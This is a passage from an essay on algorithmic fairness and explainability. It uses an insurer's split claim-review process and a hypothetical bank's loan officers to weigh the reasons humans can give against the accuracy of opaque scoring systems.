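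The insurer's method can hide unfairness in the same way. Suppose that customers in each of two towns, Northam and Southam, submit 1,000 valid claims. The system pays 90% of Northam's claims and 70% of Southam's at once, and sends the rest to employees, who wrongly reject a tenth of the valid claims they examine. They will reject 10 claims from Northam and 30 from Southam. Each customer may receive a truthful account of the employee's reasoning without learning from it that Southam's claims were three times as likely to be examined. The insurer would find this only by comparing how often the system sends each town's claims for review.

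A bank could copy the insurer by approving low-risk loans automatically and giving its officers the remaining applications without a score. The officer would then assess the baker's accounts, ask about the roadworks, and tell him her real reasons for lending or refusing. The bank would lose whatever information the system's scores provided about the hardest cases. If its officers are like most of the bail judges, who did worse than the algorithm when they departed from it, more of its decisions will be wrong. Buijsman accepts that the argument from results no longer counts against an opaque system if it leads to better results despite the difficulties of working with it. The bank would then have to decide how many extra mistakes to accept so that its officers can give applicants reasons of their own.
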